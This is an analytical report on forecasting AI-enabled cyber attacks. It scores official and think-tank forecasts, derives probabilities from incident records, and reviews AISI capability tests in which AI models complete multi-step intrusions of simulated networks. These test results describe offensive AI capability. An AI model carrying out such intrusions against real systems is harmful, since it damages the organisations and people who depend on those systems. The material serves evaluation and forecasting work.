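The third assessment, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, appeared in autumn 2026 and runs to 2028. The agency's annual review, published on 3 November, also makes judgements for that period. According to Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026), the main ones are that by 2028 attackers are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states are "highly likely" to use AI "routinely" in cyber operations to pursue their geopolitical goals. The review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026), calls a fundamental change in attackers' goals "unlikely" and an increase in their speed, scale and efficiency "highly likely".

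These judgements are bolder than the earlier ones. In 2025 the agency had forecast only a trend, that AI would "highly likely" contribute to an increased threat to critical infrastructure. The 2026 review names a kind of attack and a kind of target. The agency may also have become more confident during the year. In June Horne gave a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the agency then thought attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. "Likely" is a lower probability than "highly likely", but the two statements describe different events, so they don't prove that the agency revised a forecast.

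The ransomware judgement still needs a definition of "AI-powered malware". The term could mean malicious software that queries an AI model while it runs, which remains a fairly specialised technique, or software that criminals wrote with an AI assistant. The NCSC reported in January 2024 that ransomware groups were already using AI for coding, so under the second, looser definition the forecast requires little more than an ordinary ransomware attack on a British utility or hospital in which someone can show that AI helped. The judgement about states similarly needs a definition of "routinely".

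The deadline matters at least as much when estimating a probability for the coming year. "By 2028" could mean by the end of 2027, about 14 months after publication, or by the end of 2028, about 26 months after. Suppose "highly likely" means 85%, the middle of its range, and the chance of a first attack is the same in every month. The probability of no attack in 12 months is 0.15^(12/14), or about 20%, with the earlier deadline and 0.15^(12/26), or about 42%, with the later one.

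| Reading of "by 2028" | Chance within 3 months | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 33% | 80% |
| By the end of 2028 | 20% | 58% |

If attackers' use of AI is growing, as the NCSC believes, the chance would be lower than these figures in the early months and higher in the later months. The agency did not publish a probability for either horizon.

Headlines have since made the judgement even less precise. The agency's own press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, announced that the UK was "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", with no probability word in the headline and a deadline of November 2028. The Reuters story that ran as The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) also changed the period to "the next two years". ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks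 on critical infrastructure* (2026) stated the forecast as a certainty in its headline but used "likely" in its summary, a weaker term than the agency's own. Tech Monitor had similarly weakened an NCSC forecast in May 2025, reporting that AI tools would "likely" help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities where the NCSC had written "almost certainly".

The annual review also provides some evidence on the two earlier assessments, in which the agency expected AI to improve existing methods rather than create new ones. Constantin reports that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 used familiar methods, and that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, the misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote service. This agrees with the forecast, though the categories are so broad that an exploit designed entirely by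 AI would still count as an attack on a public-facing application.

In early December, about a month after the review, the NCSC published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Since such a post was needed within weeks, parts of the forecast to 2028 may already be out of date. The analysts had warned of something like this in 2025, when they said technical surprise was likely.

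### Judgements that no outcome could contradict

A forecast is only testable if some possible future would prove it wrong, or at least count against it. Several published judgements fail this requirement, usually because they describe something that is always true to some degree:

- In 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "likely contribute" to the global ransomware threat. One criminal with a better phishing email is a contribution.
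- The same analysts saw a "realistic possibility" that the need for expertise and money "may become less important over time". This is a possibility of a possibility, with no end date.
- In 2025 the NCSC judged that insufficient cyber security would "almost certainly" increase attackers' opportunities to misuse AI systems. It is hard to see how insufficient security could do anything else.
- It also foresaw, as "almost certain", a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. Some systems have always had better protection than others.
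- In 2026, as Martin reports, the agency wrote that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", but that this advantage "is not a given". The second statement would excuse a failure of the first.

Such statements can still be useful. The one about insufficient security is really advice, and a company that followed it would be safer. Three of the five "almost certain" key judgements from 2025 are of this kind: the two in the list, and a third that keeping pace with frontier AI would be "critical" to resilience for the next decade. Counting them all as correct forecasts would make the agency's "almost certain" look very reliable without showing how often its riskier judgements come true.

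### A forecast with a three-month window

On 28 April 2026 the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute (BISI), a London think tank, published *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026), a forecast with separate judgements for the next three months, for three to twelve months, and for the period after that. It responded to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability and offered to selected companies for defensive work under Project Glasswing. The first three months ended on 28 July, so the three judgements for that period can be compared with events.

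| Judgement to 28 July 2026 | Probability word | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid increase in the discovery of vulnerabilities | Highly likely | Yes |
| Organisations struggle to patch quickly enough | Likely | Yes, but also true before April |
| No immediate surge in large-scale AI-driven attacks | Realistic possibility | No surge visible in public evidence |

The first judgement did well. By September the year's CVE total had already passed even the higher forecast that FIRST issued in June. Chmura also gave a cause, the restricted use of Mythos-class models in Project Glasswing. That is much harder to confirm, because the CVE total doesn't show who found the flaws or what tools they used.

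Many organisations were already slow to patch before Mythos became known, so the second judgement was very unlikely to be wrong. A useful version would have included a forecast of how much a specific quantity, such as the median time large companies take to install critical patches, would rise by July.

The third judgement has a more interesting fault. Chmura wrote that there was a "realistic possibility" that there would not be any immediate surge in large-scale AI-driven attacks, because access to the best models remained restricted. BISI uses the vocabulary of British intelligence here but gives no numerical key. On the official yardstick a realistic possibility is about 40% to just under 50%. The probability of a surge is whatever remains:

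P(surge) = 1 − P(no surge) = just over 50% to about 60%

On this reading, BISI forecast that a surge within three months was more likely than not. Chmura probably meant the opposite, since restricted access is a reason to expect no surge. In everyday English, the sentence suggests only that three months without a surge was quite possible.

British officials had still seen no matching rise in exploitation by November, so "no surge" seems to have been right on the public evidence. On that outcome, the two readings give very different Brier scores, 0.30 if Chmura meant 45% and 0.06 if Chmura meant 75%. The published text doesn't make clear which was meant. BISI also didn't define "surge", and some people would apply the word to the 2026 rise in Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities.

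The reason behind the forecast held up only in part. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use. It then shut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government imposed export controls, according to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*. Access was therefore wider than Chmura had assumed for part of the window, but the expected quiet still seems to have continued.

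The second window runs until 28 April 2027. Chmura called it "likely" that other developers would reach comparable capabilities during this period. That may have happened by June, when CyberScoop named OpenAI's Daybreak alongside Fable 5 as an example of advanced hacking capability. Chmura also called it "likely" that non-state groups would become more involved in sophisticated operations, which remains an open question. The third judgement was that more exploitation of known but unpatched flaws was a "realistic possibility", which the yardstick puts below 50%. This is hard to reconcile with the summary at the top of the same page, where Chmura called such an increase "over the next months" likely, which the yardstick puts above 50%.

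Beyond a year, BISI judged both "a more contested and unstable cyber environment" and "partial stabilisation" through defensive AI to be "likely". It gave neither forecast an end date, and almost any outcome would fit one of them.

The forecast is still easier to learn from than most official ones because it has dates, so readers can find its mistakes. An independent think tank could fix most of the problems above by adding a probability table and a sentence defining a surge.

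### "Months, not years"

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies signed a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months", but named no event that would mark the transformation.

Readers interpreted the agencies' statement in different ways. The Australian Signals Directorate, which helped write it, summarised it in *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) as a warning that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. The agencies also make this point near the end of the full text. CyberScoop understood them to mean that advanced hacking capabilities would be broadly available to the public within the year. Gizmodo's headline, *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes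 Are Imminent*, presented the statement as a forecast of disaster.

The same sentence was therefore read as a remark about planning, a forecast of capability and a forecast of harm, and the evidence needed to check it depends on which reading is right. CyberScoop's version is the easiest to turn into a forecasting question, because openly available models have tended to trail those of the leading companies by about six to eight months. The question could be whether an openly available model will match Mythos Preview on a named test by June 2027. Gizmodo's version would need a definition of catastrophe, and after nearly six months little public evidence supports it.

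The Five Eyes cyber security agencies wrote their statement to get company directors to act, and most of it is advice on patching, old systems and access controls. An urgent phrase may serve that purpose better than a probability. The six agencies, from five countries, may also have been unable to agree on a number. But the statement uses "months" without giving an end date, so there is no point at which the warning could be judged wrong.

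Falsifiable wording also has limits. In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), which makes nine explicitly falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical. The paper uses a project-planning technique in which people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. It examines how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an attack, and its predictions concern how the attack may occur.

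The nine predictions are conditional on an attack taking place. They can help a developer decide which mistakes to avoid, but a government cannot use them to estimate how likely a cyber attack of this kind is in the next three months or the next year. The predictions about how an attack happens cannot be tested until one occurs, and if the first attack were biological, those specific to cyber attacks would remain untested for even longer. One attack would also be a small sample for judging nine predictions, since a single misjudgement about who the attackers are could make several of them wrong.

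### What secret sources add

Government agencies have an advantage over BISI and the Belfer Center because they can draw on classified intelligence. The NCSC uses it alongside industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Tech Monitor reported that when the second assessment came out, the minister Pat McFadden said in a speech that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment".

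Secret sources are probably most valuable for judging attackers' intentions and for learning of attempts that never become public. The Straits Times quoted Horne as saying in November that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British infrastructure. Outsiders could only guess at that, or at the 2024 judgement that there was a "realistic possibility" that some states held enough malware to train an AI model on it. The agency also sees incidents that victims keep quiet. Horne said in June that it had managed more than 200 incidents in a year affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it, and RUSI reports that the agency linked about 75% of them to states.

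Intelligence is likely to help less with the pace of AI progress, because private companies build the leading models and publish many of their test results. Readers can also rarely tell from a published official forecast whether it rests on intercepted messages or on the same company reports that everyone else has read. CyberScoop noted that the Five Eyes agencies cited no secret sources for their forecast of "months" and that much of their reasoning matched what public experts had been saying. The NCSC's first two assessments lacked confidence ratings, which would have given readers an indirect sign of how good the evidence was.

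Outsiders can't fully check the outcomes either. If a hostile state had carried out a fully automated attack in 2026, the NCSC might know that its "unlikely" event had happened and have good reasons to keep quiet. The forecast would then look correct in the public record. A correct forecast can also look wrong, if an agency prevents an attack it had predicted and cannot say so. An agency could partly solve this problem by scoring its judgements internally against classified outcomes and publishing only the totals, which would show how often its "unlikely" events happen without identifying any of them.

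## Incident records and how to turn them into probabilities

Threat assessments rest mostly on analysts' judgement, but forecasters can also start by counting past incidents. If a type of attack has occurred at a fairly steady rate for years, that base rate is a sensible first estimate for the coming months. The records are harder to work with than the arithmetic, because agencies keep them for purposes other than forecasting.

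### From a count to a probability

The forecaster picks a reference class, meaning a set of past events similar to the one in question, and counts how many occurred over a known period. Dividing the count by the length of the period gives the hazard rate λ, the expected number of events per year. The probability of at least one event in the next t years is then:

P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−λ × t)

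We can see why by dividing the period into n short slices, each with a probability of λt/n of containing an event. The chance that every slice is empty is (1 − λt/n)^n, which approaches exp(−λt) as the slices get shorter.

The Scottish Government lists five major cyber incidents in 2023, four in 2024 and five in 2025, where "major" means that several agencies had to respond together. That makes 14 in three years, or about 4.67 a year. At that rate, the probability of at least one in the next three months is 1 − exp(−4.67 × 0.25), or 69%, and for the next year it is 99%.

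The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that incidents are independent, which they often aren't. *Quarter Three Cyber Security Insights 2025*, from New Zealand's NCSC, reports 110 incidents of potential national significance, up from 56 the quarter before. The next two quarters had 90 and 77. If incidents were independent and averaged 83 a quarter, about 95% of quarters would fall between 65 and 101, but 56 and 110 are both outside that range. One campaign against a widely used product can produce many victims at once. When incidents cluster, the formula overstates the chance of at least one in a given quarter, because the same yearly total leaves more quarters empty.

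The choice of reference class usually matters more than the formula. A broad class has plenty of events, but most are unlike the one being forecast. A narrow class fits better but may have too few events to give a reliable rate. Chance alone makes the rate estimated from Scotland's 14 incidents uncertain by about a quarter in either direction, and with only four incidents the uncertainty would be about half.

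### Attacks that have not happened yet

Incident records give no past frequency for the most feared attacks. Category 1, the top level of the NCSC's severity scale, is a "national cyber emergency". Alphr's *How GCHQ plans to protect the UK from all-out cyberwar* reproduces the definition, which requires sustained disruption of essential services or an effect on national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. The scale dates from 2018, and no Category 1 incident is publicly known.

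Eight years without an event is only weak evidence that the rate is near zero. With a hazard rate of λ, the probability of seeing no events in T years is exp(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. Statisticians therefore use 3/T as a rough upper limit on the rate. For eight years, that limit is 0.375 a year, equivalent to an annual probability of 31%.

One way to get a best guess, rather than an upper limit, from eight years without an event is to assume that half an event occurred. The rate is then 0.5/8, or about 0.06 a year, which gives an annual probability of 6%. Assuming one whole event gives 12%. The record gives no reason to prefer either convention, so forecasters should say which one they used.

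Records of less severe incidents can help estimate the probability of a national emergency (Category 1). "Highly significant" incidents, one level below, rose from 1 to 4 to 12 to 18 a year over four years, according to Advania's *NCSC Annual Review 2025*. That makes 35 serious incidents, with no Category 1 incident in the same period. If we again count zero emergencies as half an event, about one serious incident in 70 would become an emergency. At 18 serious incidents a year, the hazard rate is 0.26 and the annual probability of an emergency is 23%, almost four times the earlier estimate. This estimate is higher because it assumes that emergencies become more likely as serious incidents increase, which is plausible but unproven.

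A category with no incidents in one quarter can have several in the next. *Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025*, from New Zealand's NCSC, records no incidents in the country's top two categories. The NCSC's *Quarter One Cyber Security Insights* records three in the following quarter, all in the second-highest category, and they exposed the sensitive data of thousands of people.

### Converting between three months and a year

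Converting a probability to another horizon starts with turning it back into a hazard rate. An annual probability of 20% means a rate of −ln(0.8), or 0.223 a year. A quarter of that, for three months, is 0.056, which gives a probability of 1 − exp(−0.056), or 5.4%.

If the rate is rising, less of the year's risk falls in the first quarter. If it doubles every six months, each quarter has 1.41 times the expected events of the quarter before, so the four quarters are in the proportion 1 : 1.41 : 2 : 2.83. The first quarter then has 1/7.24, or 13.8%, of the year's 0.223 expected events. That is 0.031 events, which gives a probability of 3.0%. The probability for the last quarter is 8.3%.

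| Probability for the year | Divided by four | First quarter, constant rate | First quarter, rate doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 20.0% | 33.1% | 19.9% |
| 99% | 24.8% | 68.4% | 47.1% |

Dividing an annual probability by four to get a quarterly one ignores the years in which an event happens more than once. Such years are very unusual if the event is rare, so the error is tiny when the annual probability is 5%. When it is 99%, most years have more than one event, and division gives 25% where the correct figure at a constant rate is 68%. Multiplying a quarterly probability by four is wrong for the same reason. A 30% chance per quarter would become an impossible 120% for the year, when the correct figure at a constant rate is 76%.

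A rising rate has the opposite effect, so dividing the annual probability by four overstates the first quarter's risk for a rare event. When the annual probability is 80%, the two errors happen to cancel almost exactly.

### What the official counts measure

According to Constantin, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026. It gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, a label that covers the top three of its six categories. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) gives the figures for the year before, and CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* describes the change from 2024 to 2025.

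| Year to August | Reports | Incidents needing support | Nationally significant | Share of supported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | not given | about 430 | 89 | about 21% |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

The number of nationally significant incidents more than doubled and then fell by 61%, while reports rose by 6%. Attacks may have become much more serious for one year, and staff may also have changed how they rated them. NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* describes the scale as "flexible enough" to cover everything from a national crisis to an attack on one person, which makes it better suited to emergency response than to statistical comparison. It is unclear whether the agency changed its categories, or how it applied them, after 2025. A forecast of another 204 incidents would have been 2.5 times the actual number, and a forecast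 that assumed continued growth would have been about 470.

A mistake about dates can distort an estimate as much as a change of category. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) places the 200 infrastructure incidents from Horne's June lecture between January and May 2026, a rate of 480 a year. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* reports the same speech as covering the 12 months to May. The longer period is far more plausible, since the NCSC supported only 337 incidents of every kind in the year to August. Using the shorter period would overstate the hazard rate by a factor of 2.4.

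America's best-known record, kept by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), is mostly about fraud. IC3 received just over a million complaints in 2025 and recorded losses of $20.877 billion, up 26% from 2024, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. Fraud accounted for more than $17.7 billion of those losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, and IC3 puts investment scams alone at $8.6 billion. Ransomware losses were a little above $32 million, less than 0.2% of the total, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

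That ransomware figure is almost certainly far too low. A single law firm paid a $19 million ransom in 2026. The record includes only what victims submit to the FBI, and an unknown number never report (CyberScoop, 2026). The FBI's total is convenient for experts to forecast, but it is of little use for estimating the chance of a power cut or a hospital closure.

The 2025 report was also the first to count AI-related complaints separately. IC3 received 22,364 of them (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* explains that the category consists of complaints that mention AI. The count therefore leaves out victims who never realised that a voice on the phone was synthetic, and includes those who blamed AI by mistake.

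### Why totals of losses are unstable

Most cyber attacks cost little and a few cost enormous sums, a pattern that statisticians call a heavy tail. *Who Pays?*, written by Surnow for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, gives examples. The fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid hackers $4.4 million in 2021, the casino operator Caesars paid $15 million in 2023, and North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. With the law firm's $19 million, these four cases average about $385 million, or about $13 million without Bybit. They are prominent cases, not a random sample, but such dependence on one event is typical of heavy-tailed data.

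Suppose that losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. Then attacks costing around £1 billion contribute as much to the expected yearly total as those costing around £1 million, even though they are a thousand times rarer. A record of a few years will usually contain none of the biggest attacks and so understate the average yearly loss. A short record that does include one, such as WannaCry or NotPetya in 2017, will make the average look far too high.

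Direct losses reported in New Zealand fell from NZ$12.4 million in the third quarter of 2025 to NZ$3.2 million in the fourth. They then rose to NZ$5.6 million in the next quarter, according to *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* from New Zealand's NCSC. The number of reports, however, changed by less than 10% from one quarter to the next. It is therefore better to forecast the number of attacks separately from the cost of each, and to give a range for the cost.

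### Forecasts that get an answer within a month

FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a public forecast, avoids most of these problems because it covers a huge number of similar events. It gives every published CVE a probability that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the inputs include the product's vendor, the age of the flaw, words in its description, online mentions and whether exploit code is public. The scores change daily. They don't account for how much harm an exploit would do or how well a particular organisation has protected itself.

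The original paper, *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), estimated the probability that a flaw would be exploited within a year of disclosure and found its predictions fairly well calibrated. But the median score of the exploited flaws was only 5.7%, so a team that ignored everything below 6% would have missed more than half of them. This can happen even when the probabilities are accurate, because low-risk flaws are so numerous that they account for many of the exploited ones.

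Later versions use the 30-day horizon. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) compared the scores for 1 December 2022 with exploitation over the next 30 days. On its measure of ranking, the maximum score of 1 means that every exploited flaw ranked above every unexploited one. Version 3 scored 0.78, compared with 0.43 for version 2 and 0.30 for version 1. At its recommended cut-off, version 2 flagged 4% of all vulnerabilities and caught 45% of those that attackers exploited.

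Version 5 came out in June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives it a score of 0.633 on data from May 2026, compared with 0.514 for version 4 and about 0.025 for random guessing. Empirical Security trains the model, so it was testing its own product. Version 5's score can't be compared directly with version 3's higher score from 2022, because the two tests used different vulnerabilities and different evidence of exploitation.

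A good ranking does not guarantee good calibration. If someone halved every EPSS score, the ranking would stay the same but the probabilities would be wrong. Empirical Security says that it also improved calibration in version 5, and individual scores changed substantially as a result. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* shows one flaw's score rising from 0.04% to 0.71% on the day version 5 launched. The timing suggests that the new model caused the jump, not news about the flaw. A company that tracks its total risk by adding up EPSS scores could mistake such a change for a surge in attacks.

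Frontier AI could make the system less accurate by changing which flaws attackers choose, since the system is trained on past exploitation. The system's developers would find out quickly, because they can check each day's forecasts a month later.

### Counting vulnerabilities in advance

FIRST's yearly forecasts of new CVEs get less feedback, but they can be checked against a published count. BetaNews' *Record-breaking number of vulnerabilities predicted for 2025* (2025) gives the forecast for 2025 as 41,000 to 50,000. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports a total of 48,185, which is inside the range and about 6% above the midpoint.

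The 2026 forecast did worse, but how much worse depends on which reported figure is used for the forecast. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026), by a member of FIRST's own forecasting team, gives the February forecast as 43,757 CVEs and finds that publications from January to April ran 46% above it. Infosecurity Magazine reported a median of 59,427 in February. At an even pace, that would mean about 19,800 CVEs by the end of April, close to the roughly 20,300 that Gamblin's figures imply. In September, however, experts were projecting 96,000 for the year, 62% above the higher forecast.

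Gamblin attributes the early overshoot almost entirely to two organisations that greatly increased the number of CVEs they published. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) names AI tools that search for flaws as the main cause, while APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions both AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting. These explanations are compatible, but they affect the next forecast differently because a reporting change may happen only once, while AI discovery could keep growing.

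So far, early attacks have not risen in proportion to disclosures. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts about 200 CVEs exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year and describes that number as steady. Disclosures were up by almost half on the same months of 2025, so the share exploited early must have fallen by about a third. However, the median time from publication to an entry in VulnCheck's list of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 120 days to 80, which supports the NCSC's 2025 judgement that the interval would shrink. Surnow puts the time from disclosure to "weaponization" in 2026 at 1.5 days, which shows how much such figures depend on what researchers count and which start and end points they use.

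A forecaster of single severe attacks gets far less feedback than EPSS, which gets hundreds of thousands of outcomes in a month. Suppose one analyst puts the annual probability of an attack at 4%, another puts it at 8%, and the second is right. It would take about 180 years of outcomes, on average, for the evidence to favour the second by 20 to 1. Severe attacks are also less alike than software flaws, and the technology would be unrecognisable long before the 180 years were up.

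### A starting estimate for the illustrative question

The question was whether an attack publicly attributed to attackers' substantial use of AI will interrupt an essential service in the UK or US for at least 24 hours. No attack that clearly meets these terms appears to have happened by early December 2026. One way to get a starting estimate is to take serious outages of every cause and multiply by the share that would count as AI-enabled:

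λ(AI) = λ(all serious outages) × AI share

The UK had 18 highly significant incidents in the year to August 2025. If a third of them interrupted an essential service for a day or more, that is six a year. If the US, with about five times the population, has five times as many, the two countries together have 36 a year. Both assumptions are rough, especially the one about the US.

The AI share is harder to estimate. The FBI's 2.2% is a possible starting point, but it covers complaints, mostly about fraud, that merely mention AI. An outage counts here only if AI did a substantial part of the work and someone has said so publicly. That is a reason to use a much lower figure, though attackers' growing use of AI since 2025 is a reason to raise it. The starting assumption here is that 0.5% of serious outages in 2027, or one in 200, will qualify, which gives 36 × 0.005 = 0.18 expected events.

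| Assumed AI share | Whole of 2027 | January to March, constant rate | January to March, rate doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 16% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| 2.2% | 55% | 18% | 10% |

The starting estimate is therefore 16% for 2027 and about 3% for its first quarter, between the estimates from the constant and rising rates. On the official British yardstick, these are "highly unlikely" and a "remote chance". The record leaves these estimates very uncertain. In the table, changing the AI share alone moves the 2027 estimate from 3.5% to 55%. The estimate also depends on the count of outages. If highly significant incidents fell in 2026 as steeply as nationally significant ones did, the 2027 estimate would drop from 16% to 7%.

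Treating the question as a class with no events gives a rough check. About four years have passed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Counting half an event over those four years gives a rate of 0.125 per year, or a 12% chance of an event within a year. If the count starts instead in September 2025, when Anthropic detected the espionage campaign run largely by AI, the record covers only about 15 months and the same method gives 33%. The later start is easier to defend, because few attackers could have met the question's terms with the models of 2022, and it suggests that 16% may be too low.

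## Capability tests and what their trends predict

The starting estimate of 16% for 2027 depends heavily on a guess about the share of serious outages in which AI will do substantial work. Incident records are too short to show how fast that share is changing. Tests of AI models can give earlier evidence because governments and companies can run them before attackers can use the model. But the tests measure only capability, so a forecaster also has to judge how much any improvement will increase harm to real victims.

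### How the tests work

The simplest tests come from hacking competitions known as capture-the-flag. The model must exploit a deliberate flaw in a program or website to retrieve hidden text, the "flag". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 96 short tasks of this general kind. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest suit specialists with more than ten years' experience. No model could complete the hardest tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

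Each of these tasks covers only a few skills, whereas a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

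Time horizons put different models on one scale. Testers work out how long a human expert needs for each task, then find the task length at which a model succeeds at a set rate, such as 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This means the model would succeed at four in five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, as long as they resemble the tasks in the suite. The model itself may take more or less time.

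These figures are rougher than they look. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used specialists' estimates for the rest. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This limit makes results comparable over time, but the results understate what a model could do with more tokens.

### Doubling times at three months and one year

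In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, which makes it less likely that the faster trend is a quirk of AISI's tasks.

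If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by this factor:

growth = 2^(t/d)

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 12 months | A one-hour horizon after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3-fold | 2.8-fold | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 1.6-fold | 5.9-fold | 5 hours 52 minutes |
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 8-fold | 8 hours |

The choice of trend matters far more for a one-year forecast than for a three-month one. Assuming a four-month doubling time instead of eight months makes the predicted horizon only 30% longer after three months, but 2.8 times as long after a year. Small changes in the data also affect the one-year forecast: leaving out any single model puts AISI's estimate of the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which implies between 5.3-fold and 7.6-fold growth over a year.

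Neither trend predicted the spring of 2026 well. Going from Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes to one of eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at the slower rate and 23 at the faster one. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced just over six months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, completed all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacker among the models of its time, so this comparison exaggerates how far the trends fell short. But even starting from a horizon of one hour, reaching eight hours would have taken 14 months at the faster rate.

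AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and it warns that its curve is not a prediction. The suite could not resolve this because it had become too easy. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so when a model completes every task, the suite shows that the model's time horizon exceeds 12 hours but not by how much.

### The results of 2026

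AISI's cyber ranges still separated the best models after the short tasks no longer did. Besides The Last Ones, AISI has published results for Cooling Tower, which simulates a network with industrial equipment, and for Zero Energy, its hardest range.

| Network | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
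| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It averaged 22 of the test's 32 steps across its attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 was the second to finish, and AISI took this to mean that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

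With only ten runs, the rise from three completions to six may be partly luck, because a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly finish three times. Completing Cooling Tower is firmer evidence of progress, because no model had done it before.

Ranges can also make steady progress look sudden. If a model has a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps and only one try at each, it will finish 0.95^32, or 19%, of its runs. At 99% per step, it will finish 72%. Real models can retry, which weakens the effect, but a smaller improvement in skill can still produce a jump from rare to regular success.

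Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the launch partners as mainly large commercial technology firms. More than 40 other organisations also had access, and Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits. In June, about nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic made a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, generally available.

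The result for Zero Energy, the simulated network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, came in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to find their own routes, and did so by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released about two months earlier.

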